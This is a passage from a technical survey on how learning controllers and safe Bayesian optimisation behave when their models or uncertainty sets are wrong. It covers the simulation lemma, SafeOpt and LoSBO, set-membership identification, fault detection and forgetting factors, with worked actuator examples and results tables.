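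However, the ε² term has no factor for the number of features, which appears to conflict with the ε√d barrier. In the earlier example, k arms have nearly orthogonal features, and one arm has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. If the reference policy picks every arm equally often and η is 2 log k, the best policy is worth at least ½ after the penalty. The agent's policies are worth almost nothing until it tests the arm with reward 1, which takes about k/2 tests on average. Yet if k = d³, ε² can be as small as about 8(log k)/d, so the stated bound on the average regret over the first k/4 rounds falls towards zero as d grows. An extra factor of d on the ε² term would remove the conflict.

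For episodes of H steps, Hong and colleagues give an extra regret of order ηH³ε² per episode, where ε is the error in fitting the value of each step, given the agent's estimates for the next one. Both algorithms need ε as an input. If it is unknown, they suggest running copies with a grid of values for ε under a model-selection algorithm, much as Foster and colleagues do. The chosen value also has to bound the error for every context and action, which is a strong requirement for a reward model that scores text. Hong and colleagues note that, according to recent studies of training on human feedback, the penalty alone can fail when the reward model occasionally makes very large errors.

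## What a wrong set does to robust and safe controllers

A controller uses its uncertainty set to decide which commands are safe, so a wrong set can lead to unsafe commands as well as lost reward. A policy's worst value over the set is a guaranteed lower bound on its real value only if the set contains the true model. Computing the worst value does not check this, because the computation uses only models in the set. Adaptive predictive controllers, such as the one Parsi and colleagues simulated, also need the set to contain the true model to guarantee that states and commands stay within their limits.

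The actuator from the first section must not produce a response above 1.2. After the interval for its gain narrows to 0.98–1.02, the agent sends a command of about 1.18. If the true gain is 1.1, the response is about 1.3 and the valve breaks. With the original interval of 0.5–1.5, the agent would have sent 0.8, and the response would have been a harmless 0.88.

### How far off a predicted value can be

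When the set misses the truth, the agent may still have a model that is nearly right. Small errors in a model's transition probabilities can add up to a large error in a policy's value, though. Suppose rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, so that the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ). Let δ be the ℓ1 distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one, meaning the sum of the absolute differences, and suppose it is at most δ everywhere. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the gap between the real value V of any policy π and the value V̂ that the model predicts for it:

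$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 49.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. An ℓ1 distance of 0.01 means the model puts 0.5% of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong next state can change the remaining reward by up to 100, so one step contributes an error of at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495. The discounted sum over all steps multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which gives 49.5.

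Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this overstates the error. The lemma charges another 0.5% at every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced all of the probability, and it keeps charging. In fact, the model can only misplace probability that is still in the right place. The predicted and real distributions over states therefore overlap by at least 0.995ᵗ after t steps, which is 61% after 100 steps and 37% after 200. This gives the bound

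$$|V^\pi - \hat V^\pi| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta/2)}$$

or 33.1 in the example. With γ = 0.999, the old bound is 4,995 on a scale that ends at 1,000, and the new one is 833.

No smaller bound is possible, because a system with two states reaches this one. An example is a machine that earns 1 per step while it works and nothing once it has broken down. In the model it never breaks down, but the true probability of a breakdown is 0.005 per step. The expected return is 100 under the model and 66.9 in reality. An agent that watches the machine for 100 steps has a 61% chance of seeing no breakdown, so its data may agree perfectly with the model.

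An agent that plans with the wrong model can lose up to twice the model's error in valuing a policy. The model may undervalue the best policy by 33.1 and overvalue the chosen one by 33.1, a total loss of 66.2. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) still relies on the simulation lemma. Citing Lobel and Parr, it argues that further improvement must come from how developers train the model, because sharper analysis can add little.

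The same bound gives a weaker guarantee for a set that misses the truth. If some model in the set is within 0.01 of the truth everywhere, a policy's real value is at most 33.1 below its worst value over the set. A policy whose worst value over the set is 60 could then have a real value as low as 26.9. A wider set is more likely to contain such a model, but an agent that doesn't know how far the nearest model is from the truth can't calculate how much to subtract.

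### Robust planning with a shrinking list of models

Sun, Qi and Shen (2025), in *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, study an agent that starts with a list of candidate models and plans for the worst of those that remain. At each stage of an episode, it looks at the state-action pair it has tried most often. It drops any candidate whose predicted probabilities there differ from the observed frequencies by more than a threshold that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the allowed chance of failure, the true model is never dropped, and the worst case over the remaining candidates is a lower bound in every episode.

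The proof requires the true model to be on the list. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a short list may omit it and that lengthening the list can slow learning. In their simulations with ten random candidates, the robust agent did better than a standard optimistic algorithm that used no list for the first 400 episodes, but often did slightly worse after 2,000.

The planner's lower bound can still hold when the list of candidates leaves out the true model. It holds if the true rewards and probabilities at each state and action are a weighted average of the candidates' values, because the planner picks the worst candidate separately for each state and action, and an average is never below the minimum.

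Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the uncertainty set contains success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The true probability is 0.8. With both candidates in the set, the planner guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5, which holds because the true value is 0.8. Dropping 0.5 raises the guarantee to 0.9 and makes it false, even though the data favour 0.9 as the candidate closer to the truth.

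With the threshold of Sun and colleagues, four possible next states, eight stages, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the agent drops the 0.5 model after about 700 visits and the 0.9 model after about 6,200. Between those points, it plans with only the 0.9 model, which is wrong. A Bayesian agent comes to favor that model much sooner, typically giving it 99% probability after about 31 observations.

Choi and Li's planner for surveillance aircraft, described earlier, uses such a Bayesian rule. Once only one candidate is left, the minimum over the set is just that candidate's value, so robust and ordinary planning coincide. Before that, the two planners' values differ by at most

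$$\frac{\Delta_r + \gamma M \Delta_P}{1-\gamma}$$

where Δ_r and Δ_P are the largest differences in reward and transition probabilities between the most probable candidate and the others still in the set, and M is a bound on the value. Choi and Li present this convergence as a benefit, which it is if the remaining candidate is the true one. If it isn't, the planner has no more protection than one that trusted a single model from the start.

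Choi and Li's planner might not detect a wrong set, because it updates its beliefs from sensor readings but not from whether a threat has exposed the aircraft. Suppose an unlisted threat produces the same readings as a listed type that exposes the aircraft 2% of the time, but really exposes it 50% of the time. With the penalty of 50 per exposure from their first experiment, the planner calculates an expected penalty of 1 each time it senses, when the true expected penalty is 25. Past exposures also reduce the reward, but by the same amount for every action, so they don't change the plan.

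In that experiment, the planner that kept all three types in its set always chose the same cautious sensing mode. That caution might also help against an unlisted threat, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### Tuning a machine without unsafe trials

Engineers often have to tune a controller on the real machine, where a bad setting can cause a crash. Safe Bayesian optimisation automates this tuning. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, tries only settings that its confidence bounds show to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety limits and used it to tune a quadrotor's controller.

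In the simplest version, an unknown function f gives the performance of each setting a, and performance must never fall below a limit h. The algorithm models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After t trials, this gives a mean μₜ(a) and a standard deviation σₜ(a) for every setting, and the confidence band is

$$\mu_t(a) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_t(a), \qquad \beta_t = B + \text{an allowance for noise}$$

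SafeOpt starts with at least one setting the engineer knows is safe. It adds another setting to the safe set if the lower bound on f at a safe setting, minus the most f could fall between that setting and the new one, is still at least h. It then tries the safe setting where f is most uncertain, among those that might be the best or might lead to new safe ones.

The algorithm intersects each new band with all earlier ones, so the band never widens, and settings are never removed from the safe list. If a band wrongly excludes f, later data can't correct it, and a setting that becomes unsafe as the machine wears stays on the list.

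B is an assumed upper limit on the norm of f, which measures how much and how sharply f varies. The function f can be pictured as a sum of smooth bumps of a standard width. One bump of height 3 has a norm of 3, and four such bumps far apart have a norm of 6. A feature much narrower than the standard bump requires many large bumps that nearly cancel, so its norm can be very large. The norm depends on the whole function, including its values at settings nobody has tried. B plays the same role in the band as S, the bound on the length of θ, plays in the confidence ellipsoid.

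Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that engineers cannot supply this number. Several exact formulas for the norm exist, but they know of no way to get a numerical bound from realistic prior knowledge in non-trivial cases. They also found that every implementation they knew of replaced the proper βₜ with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice if it depends on the norm.

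Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect on 100 randomly generated functions, each with a norm of exactly 10. They set each safety limit slightly below the function's average and ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. For algorithms that used a proper confidence band, they allowed a 1% probability of failure. In the table, performance runs from 0% at the safety limit to 100% at the function's maximum. LoSBO is their own alternative.

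| Algorithm | Exploration never started | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average failure rate is within the allowed 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and with the worst one, more than one run in eight has a violation. A correct B does not help if the standard bump is wrong. Violations also occurred when Fiedler and colleagues made the assumed bumps four times too wide.

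An engineer could choose a huge B to be safe, but then the algorithm may never leave its starting point. Suppose the first setting performs 0.2 above the limit, σ there is 0.03 and the allowance for noise is 2. With B = 2.5, the lower bound is 0.2 − 4.5 × 0.03 = 0.065 above the limit, which leaves some room to explore. With B = 20, the lower bound is 0.46 below the limit, and the algorithm would need roughly 11 times as many measurements of the same setting before it could try another. Runs of 20 trials rarely allow that. Even with the correct B, 30% of runs could not start. An engineer who has no idea what a normal B would be will also find it hard to know what counts as huge.

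### Safety from a slope limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, doesn't use the norm to decide what is safe. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how steeply f can change, and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring y at setting a, the algorithm adds every setting a′ for which

$$y - E - L\,|a - a'| \ge h$$

The real performance at a is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L|a − a′| between a and a′, so a′ is safe. If L and E are valid, this holds with certainty, not just with high probability. For example, if the limit is 0, the measurement y is 0.5, E is 0.1 and L is 2, every setting within 0.2 of a is safe.

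LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to choose among the safe settings, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make it choose an unsafe setting. In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations with β = 2, the same value that caused violations in SafeOpt, and it performed better than SafeOpt did with the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO always explores enough, and they suspect that it doesn't on some functions.

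The guarantee now depends on L and E. If the true slope in the small example can reach 4, performance could be as low as −0.4 at a setting that LoSBO classifies as safe. Gaussian noise has no hard limit, so even if E is three standard deviations, there is a 2.7% chance that at least one of 20 readings exceeds the true value by more than E, which could let an unsafe setting onto the list. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, added 10%, and set E to twice the real noise limit. The zero in the table therefore shows that LoSBO works with valid limits, but the experiments didn't test whether engineers can find such limits.

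Fiedler and colleagues reply that a slope limit at least has a clear physical meaning, and that engineers can sometimes derive one from physics or a detailed simulation. They advise against estimating it during tuning, because the trials used to estimate it would also have to be safe.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) object in *PACSBO* that engineers usually don't know the slope or noise limits either. Their algorithm keeps SafeOpt's use of the norm but estimates B as data arrive. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, makes a first estimate. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the measurements and calculates their norms. If the estimate is below the average of these norms plus a statistical margin, the algorithm generates more functions. If the estimate is still too low, the algorithm multiplies it by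 a safety factor.

In one example, SafeOpt assumed a norm of 0.4 when the true norm was 2, and it tried unsafe settings. PACSBO raised its estimate of the norm and stayed safe. Tokmak and colleagues had also deliberately made the random functions too smooth, so the statistical check gave little protection and the result depended on the neural network. PACSBO also tuned the controller of a real inverted pendulum without a failure, but that test had only 15 samples.

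The theorem for PACSBO assumes that the random functions' norms are, on average, at least as large as the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements, and the random functions vary too little. They also left a proof of safety for later work.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues gave that proof in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025). They take one of the largest norms among the random functions instead of the average. To cover the true norm with 90% probability, at a confidence level of 99%, they need at least 64 random functions. The guarantee doesn't depend on the neural network, but it assumes that the true function's norm and those of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Instead of guessing the norm, an engineer has to trust that a random generator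 produces functions like the one the machine follows.

Measurements alone cannot justify that trust. If the trials are 0.1 apart, a deep dip narrower than 0.1 can lie between two of them without affecting either reading. A function with that dip fits the data as well as a smooth one does, but its norm is far larger. Online conformal correction can't detect the dip in advance either, because it adjusts the width of the bounds only after observing errors. An algorithm that assumes the function is smooth may classify the settings between two good trials as safe and discover the dip by trying a setting inside it.

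## When no model fits: empty sets and model invalidation

An agent with a hard bound on the noise can sometimes prove that its model is wrong. If the set of parameters consistent with the data becomes empty, no model in the class could have produced the data under that bound. Whether and how soon this happens depends on the agent's commands, the noise bound and the approximations the agent uses to store the set.

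### Cutting out a slab with every reading

Engineers use the term "set-membership identification" for learning with consistent sets, which *A new approach for combined model class selection and parameters learning* (2026) credits to Witsenhausen and Schweppe. Each reading rules out the parameters that would need noise beyond the assumed bound W, so a reading y taken with features z leaves the parameters θ for which $\theta^\top z$ is within W of y. With two parameters, these form a strip between two parallel lines, and with more they form a slab. Each new consistent set lies inside the one before, as *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) notes, so an empty set stays empty.

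With one parameter, the agent only has to compare the highest lower end with the lowest upper end. With several, it can solve a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints:

$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\; s \quad \text{subject to} \quad |y_t - \theta^\top z_t| \le W + s \;\text{ for all } t, \qquad \theta \in \Theta_0$$

Here Θ₀ is the initial set. If the smallest possible s is positive, the consistent set is empty, and the noise bound would have to grow by that amount for some θ to fit.

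The curved actuator from earlier responds with u + 0.3u², while the agent's model is θu. The agent assumes a noise bound of 0.1 and starts with gains between 0 and 3. Without noise, the reading at u = 1 is 1.3, which leaves gains from 1.2 to 1.4. The reading at u = 2 is 3.2, which leaves (3.2 ± 0.1)/2, or 1.55 to 1.65. These intervals don't overlap, so the set is empty after two readings. By contrast, least squares produced a narrow interval around 1.54 from 1,000 readings at the same two commands.

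For any noise within the bound, the reading at u = 1 rules out every gain above 1.5, and the reading at u = 2 rules out every gain below 1.5. The set of possible gains is therefore empty unless both noise values are exactly at their limits, in which case it could contain only 1.5.

### What an empty set proves

An empty set proves that the model class, the noise bound or the assumption of a constant parameter is wrong, but not which. (The class here includes the initial set, which may have been too small.) The two readings above have at least three explanations:

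- The response is curved.
- The gain is 1.5 and the noise reaches 0.2.
- The gain was 1.3 at the first reading and had risen to 1.6 by the second.

The agent can learn more by sending u = 1 several more times. Readings near 1.3 would point to a curved response, and readings near 1.6 to a changed gain. If the readings differ by more than 0.2, either the noise bound is wrong or the gain is still changing.

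### A wrong model that the test never catches

The curved actuator fails the test quickly because the agent tries two very different commands. Now let the commands stay between 0.9 and 1.1, and let the actual noise stay within 0.05 while the agent still assumes 0.1. A reading with noise n leaves the gains

$$1 + 0.3u + \frac{n \pm 0.1}{u}$$

The highest lower end, about 1.285, comes from u = 1.1 and n = 0.05. The lowest upper end, about 1.326, comes from u = 0.9 and n = −0.05. The set therefore settles near [1.285, 1.326] and never becomes empty.

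At u = 2, the agent predicts a response of at most 2 × 1.326 + 0.1, or about 2.75, but the actual response is 3.2. If a response above 3 would damage the valve, the agent would still consider u = 2 safe. The reading from that command would empty the set, but only after the valve was damaged.

The misfit narrows the interval, as noise beyond the assumed bound does. The interval is 0.04 wide here, but would be about 0.09 wide if the response were exactly 1.3u.

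The gap between the assumed and actual noise hides the curvature. If the actual noise reached more than about 0.07, the set would eventually become empty even with these commands. This could take a long time, because the set empties only after the agent gets both a large positive error near u = 1.1 and a large negative one near u = 0.9.

### Noise bounds that are too loose

If the assumed bound exceeds the actual one by s, then with a command of u = 1 the interval never gets narrower than ±s. With u = 2, the limit is ±s/2, because the agent divides each reading's uncertainty by the command. *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems* (Li, Shi and Shi, 2025) proves a general version for linear systems. If the data keep providing information about every direction, the remaining error is at most s/β, where β measures how strongly the inputs excite the weakest direction. More data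 at the same level of excitation cannot reduce this limit.

A loose bound also hides changes. Suppose the gain jumps from 1 to 1.1 after the interval has settled at 1 ± s, with u = 1 throughout. Readings after the jump eventually rule out everything outside 1.1 ± s. If s is below 0.05, the two intervals don't overlap and the set becomes empty. If s is at least 0.1, the overlap contains the new gain. If s is at least 0.05 but below 0.1, the intervals overlap, but the overlap excludes the new gain. With s = 0.07, for example, the agent ends up certain that the gain is between 1.03 and 1.07, when it is 1.1.

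When the bound is exact, the test reacts quickly. If the noise is uniform up to 0.173 and the set has closed around 1, a jump to 1.1 empties it after about 3.5 readings on average. A least-squares interval based on 1,000 earlier readings would need about 260,000 steps to reach the new gain. (If the gain is supposed to drift, and the agent knows how fast it can, it can widen the set by that much before each cut.)

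### Noise bounds that are too tight

A bound that is too tight can remove the true parameter well before the set becomes empty. In an earlier example, the agent assumed a noise bound of 0.173, but the noise was uniform up to 0.2. By the fifth reading, the agent had ruled out the true gain in about half of all runs, but it took until about the thirteenth reading for the set to become empty in half of all runs. In between, the agent has a small set that excludes the truth, and the test for an empty set does not detect the problem.

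Gaussian noise eventually exceeds any fixed bound. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and an assumed bound of 0.3, the set typically becomes empty after about 450 readings, even if the response is exactly θu. Raising the bound delays this but makes the test less sensitive to real errors in the model.

Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, avoid this by bounding the average squared noise instead of each noise value. For the actuator, their set contains every θ that satisfies

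$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t - \theta u_t)^2 \le \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N}}\right)^2$$

where σ is the assumed standard deviation and N the number of readings. For Gaussian noise and a 5% chance of failure, κ is about 3.7. The set is an interval around the least-squares estimate. If σ is right and the inputs are varied enough, it closes on the true parameter. If σ is too high, it stops shrinking, and if σ is too low, it becomes empty. An empty set is then strong evidence but not proof, because the noise can exceed the limit by chance.

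The test can also detect a wrong response, because misfit adds to the average squared error. For the curved actuator with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the set becomes empty after about a dozen readings if half are taken at u = 1 and half at u = 2. If the commands are instead spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, the misfit adds only 3% to the noise variance, and the test needs about 63,000 readings. In that case, if the agent overestimates σ by even 2%, the set never becomes empty.

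In simulations of a linear oscillator, Brändle and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 1 when the true value was 1.1. Their set became empty, which alerts the agent to the error, while two existing methods gave no warning. At that point, the set from one of these methods contained the true system in 93% of runs instead of the promised 95%. The loss is small, and by the formula it takes about 1,700 readings to detect.

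When the agent's assumptions are right, though, its set is much wider than the textbook interval. After 10,000 readings at u = 1, the half-width is about 0.028, compared with 0.002. Brändle and colleagues prove that the width shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of N, and their simulations suggest that it shrinks no faster.

### Simplified sets can miss a contradiction

The exact set can gain two faces with every reading and soon becomes too complicated to plan with, so controllers often replace it with a simpler shape that contains it. In *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2020), the designer chooses the directions of the faces in advance, and a linear program moves each face inward as far as the data allow. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (Parsi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also fixes the number of faces.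 One version of its controller uses boxes with sides parallel to the axes, because their corners are easy to compute.

The simpler shape never removes a parameter that the exact set keeps, so it causes no extra false alarms. If it is empty, the exact set is empty too. But the exact set can be empty when the simpler shape is not. In one example, two valves feed one pipe, each with an unknown gain between 0 and 1, and the agent measures only the total flow, with a noise bound of 0.1. It opens both valves to 1 and reads 1.0, so the gains add up to between 0.9 and 1.1. These gains form a diagonal strip across the square of possible gains, and the smallest box around the strip is the whole square. The agent stores only the box, so it has learned nothing from the reading. If one valve then changes and the next reading is 1.4, the gains must add up to between 1.3 and 1.5. The two strips don't overlap,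 so the exact set is empty, but the new strip still crosses the box, so the agent doesn't detect the change.

An agent would catch this if it also allowed diagonal faces, or if it applied both strips before simplifying. Lu et al. and Parsi et al. combine a window of recent readings in this way before each update, but their methods can still miss contradictions with readings from before the window.

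Lu and colleagues prove that the simplified set still closes on the truth in the long run if the noise bound is tight and the inputs are varied enough, but their guaranteed rate is much slower than for the exact set. For the exact set, one disturbance close enough to the right limit at the right moment rules out a given wrong parameter. For the simplified set, the proof requires every disturbance in a window to be near its limit. If each has a 10% chance of this and the window has four steps, the probability per window falls from 10% to 0.01%. When the noise bound is loose, their upper bound on the remaining error is also larger for the simplified set.

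Li and colleagues save computation differently, by keeping a reading only if it cuts deeply enough into the current set. With three parameters and a threshold halfway between keeping every cut and keeping only those that reach the centre, each kept reading removes at least 5% of the set's volume. The agent keeps any reading that contradicts the whole set, because such a reading makes the deepest possible cut. But discarding shallow cuts leaves the set larger, so a later reading may fit it even though it would have contradicted the exact set.

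In *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems*, Tsolakis, Ferranti and Reppa (2024) measured the detection delay on a simulated boat with three thrusters. Each thruster has a health parameter, which is 1 if the thruster works normally and 0 if it produces no thrust. Twenty seconds into the run, the right thruster lost 80% of its thrust. The agent detected the fault after 1 second with a simple box, and after 0.56 seconds with extra faces that cut off the box's edges.

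Tsolakis and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent ignores sensor noise. Because of this noise, the agent doesn't know exactly what state the boat was in before each step. Their method calculates the range of motion that states near the measured one could produce, and widens each slab accordingly. An older method ignored the noise, and its set became empty several times although every thruster was healthy. The new method had no false alarms, but the simulation drew all noise from within the bounds the method assumed.

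### How long to watch for a given fault

Model invalidation means proving from data that no model in a given class can explain the data. Engineers originally used it to check models before designing controllers around them. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2017) applies it to switched systems, which have several modes with different linear equations. A heating system, for instance, may follow different equations depending on which pumps are running. The agent cannot see which mode is active, and its measurements of the state are noisy.

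The agent therefore asks whether any combination of modes, states, noise values and parameters within their limits could have produced the data. With three modes and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of modes. Harirchi and Ozay write the question as a mixed-integer linear program. Binary variables mark which mode is active at each step, and only the active mode's equations have to hold. Solvers can rule out many sequences at once. If the admissible states are bounded, the program has no solution if and only if the model cannot explain the data.

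This requires no description of what might go wrong, but the program grows with every reading. If the agent also has a model of a particular fault, a short window of recent readings may be enough. Harirchi and Ozay call a fault T-detectable if no sequence of T inputs and outputs could come from both the healthy system and the faulty one. If such a fault occurs and persists, a test on the latest T readings is certain to detect it within T steps, for any noise within its bounds.

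The actuator shows why such a T may not exist. Let its healthy gain be 1 and its faulty gain 0.85, with u = 1 and a noise bound of 0.1. Healthy readings lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and faulty ones between 0.75 and 0.95. Any number of readings between 0.9 and 0.95 would fit both gains, so the fault is not T-detectable for any T. In practice, the agent would almost certainly notice the fault. If the noise is uniform, a faulty reading has a 25% chance of falling in the overlap, and the chance of ten in a row is about one in a million.

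Now suppose the valve fills a tank, adding an amount equal to its gain at each step, and a sensor measures the water level with an error of at most 0.1. The faulty valve falls another 0.15 behind the healthy one at each step. Three readings can still fit both models, but four cannot, so the fault is 4-detectable. This guarantee fails if the allowed commands include zero, because with the valve unused, both models can produce the same readings forever. It also fails if the inflow can vary by 0.075 per step, because a healthy valve with low inflow can then look the same as a faulty one with high inflow.

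To find the smallest T, the agent's designer can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program has no solution. This search may never end, and Harirchi and Ozay note that proving this is notoriously hard. Harirchi, Yong and Ozay (2017), in *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models*, therefore calculate how far apart the noise in the two models must be to produce identical readings, as a fraction of the largest difference the bounds allow. For the tank, this fraction is 0 for one reading, 0.375 for two and 0.75 for three, and matching a fourth reading would need more noise than the bounds allow.

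For the actuator without a tank, the index stays at 0.75 no matter how many readings the agent takes. Such a plateau suggests that waiting longer won't help, and its height shows how much more accurate the sensor would have to be. Here, a sensor with errors below 0.075 instead of 0.1 would reveal the fault in a single reading.

If the agent has models of several faults, it can also test each one against the data to see which remain possible. This helps narrow down what went wrong, which an empty set alone does not show. But if the actual fault is not among those modeled, the data may rule out every model, or a wrong model may fit.

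### Responding to an empty set

A robust controller has no usable guarantee when its uncertainty set is empty. It treats a command as safe if no model in the set makes the command unsafe, so with no models left, every command passes. The software therefore has to check whether the set is empty before planning, and the agent needs some way to continue if it is.

The table shows several responses applied to the two noise-free readings from the curved actuator, 1.3 at u = 1 and 3.2 at u = 2. The last column gives the predicted output at u = 3 before noise, where the actual output is 5.7.

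| Response to the empty set | Gains that remain | Prediction at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Relax the noise bound to 0.2 | 1.5 only | 4.5 |
| Drop the reading at u = 1 | 1.55 to 1.65 | 4.65 to 4.95 |
| Drop the reading at u = 2 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3.6 to 4.2 |
| Add a constant to the model | gain and constant both vary | 4.8 to 5.4 |
| Add a squared term to the model | gain and curvature both vary | 5.1 to 6.3 |
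| Restart from the initial set | 0 to 3 | 0 to 9 |

Relaxing the bound by the smallest amount that works is a mistake. The linear program gives s = 0.1, so the new bound is 0.2 and the only gain that fits is 1.5. The agent therefore becomes certain of one model just after proving that its assumptions are wrong. A larger bound lets more gains fit, but the agent would need a bound of 0.45 before its predictions for u = 3, including noise, reached 5.7, and the two readings give it no reason to choose that value.

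The statistical set of Brändle and colleagues has the same weakness. They suggest adjusting the assumed noise covariance when the set becomes empty, which is the right fix if that covariance was the problem. With the curved actuator and equal numbers of readings at u = 1 and u = 2, raising σ from 0.1 to about 0.21 would make the set shrink around 1.54, the same wrong value that least squares gives.

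Dropping outliers makes sense if a sensor occasionally fails. One reading of 3.2 among a hundred readings near 1.3, all at u = 1, is probably a glitch. But if the 3.2 reading came from u = 2, it is the only evidence that the response is curved, and a rule that drops as few readings as possible would remove it. Before dropping a reading, the agent can repeat the command that produced it to see whether the reading recurs.

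Enlarging the model class works here only if the agent adds the right term. A model with an added squared term and one with an added constant fit both readings equally well, but only the first gives a range that contains 5.7. Either model can fit any two readings at different nonzero commands, so the agent needs a reading at a third command to test them. A larger class is also harder to prove wrong, and it leaves the agent with a wider uncertainty set.

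A restart suits a parameter that has changed and then stays constant. In Tsolakis and colleagues' boat example, the agent returns to the initial set once its current set becomes empty, then learns the thrusters' new condition from fresh data. If the interval for a thruster's health after the restart doesn't overlap the interval from just before the set became empty, the agent concludes that this thruster is faulty. With the curved actuator, restarting only postpones the problem. The set shrinks around a new gain while the agent stays near one command, and becomes empty again when the agent moves to a very different command.

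While the agent works out the cause, it can hand over to a fallback controller, as long as the fallback's safety doesn't depend on the rejected model. Closing the valve, for example, might be safe whatever the actuator's gain is. Repeating a command that has worked before is safe if the response is curved but constant, though it may not be if the gain has changed.

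## Forgetting old data

An agent can allow for change without waiting for its set to become empty. It can give old readings less and less weight, so that they have little influence by the time they are out of date. Recursive least squares does this with a forgetting factor λ, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies the weight of every earlier reading at each step. After a reading y with features X, the agent updates the matrix V from the confidence ellipsoid, which engineers call the information matrix, and then the estimate:

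$$V_t = \lambda V_{t-1} + X_t X_t^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_t = \hat\theta_{t-1} + V_t^{-1}X_t\,(y_t - X_t^\top\hat\theta_{t-1})$$

With λ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, and V keeps growing. With a smaller λ, V levels off once each new reading adds as much as the discount removes. For the actuator at u = 1, that level is 1/(1 − λ), the agent's effective memory, which is 100 readings for λ = 0.99.

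A limited memory also keeps the interval from shrinking below a certain width. With unequal weights, the noise averages out as it would over (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) = 199 equally weighted readings, so the half-width settles near 0.196/√199, or 0.014, however long the agent collects data.

In the earlier example, the gain jumped from 1 to 2 after 1,000 steps. With λ = 0.99, the readings from before the jump make up 0.99ᵐ of the total weight after m new readings, so the error is also 0.99ᵐ. It falls below 0.014 after about 425 steps. The table shows other choices of λ, and its last column is for the drift of 0.0001 per step.

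| λ | Half-width after 10,000 steps | Steps to recover from the jump | Lag after 10,000 steps of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | about 30 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | about 425 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | about 5,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | about 42,000 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.002 | about 26 million | 0.5 |

According to *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (Goel, Bruce and Bernstein, 2020), engineers usually find λ by trial and error, suitable values typically lie between 0.99 and 0.9999, and performance is often extremely sensitive to the choice.

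Forgetting limits the lag under drift but doesn't restore coverage. With λ = 0.99, the lag is 0.01 and the half-width is 0.014, so the 95% interval contains the current gain only about 71% of the time. To restore coverage, the agent would have to add the lag to the half-width, which requires knowing how fast the gain drifts.

### Sliding windows

An agent can also weight its last w readings equally and ignore the rest. A window of 199 readings gives the same half-width as λ = 0.99. It also gives the same lag under a steady drift, because the average age of the data is 99 steps in both cases.

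After a jump, the window's error falls linearly and reaches zero once the last old reading has dropped out. When the gain jumps from 1 to 2, the window's interval contains the new gain within 197 steps, compared with 425 for exponential weights. Exponential weights reduce the error faster at first, so they bring the interval back to the truth sooner for jumps smaller than about 0.07. They also need less storage, because the agent keeps only V and the estimate, while with a window it must keep every reading until it drops out.

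### Windup

Forgetting relies on new information to replace the old. Suppose the agent with λ = 0.99 leaves the actuator idle for 1,000 steps. With u = 0, the readings contain only noise and add nothing to V, but the agent still multiplies V by 0.99 at every step. V falls from 100 to 0.0043, so its inverse, which sets how strongly the agent reacts to new readings, grows by a factor of about 23,000. Engineers call this growth covariance windup.

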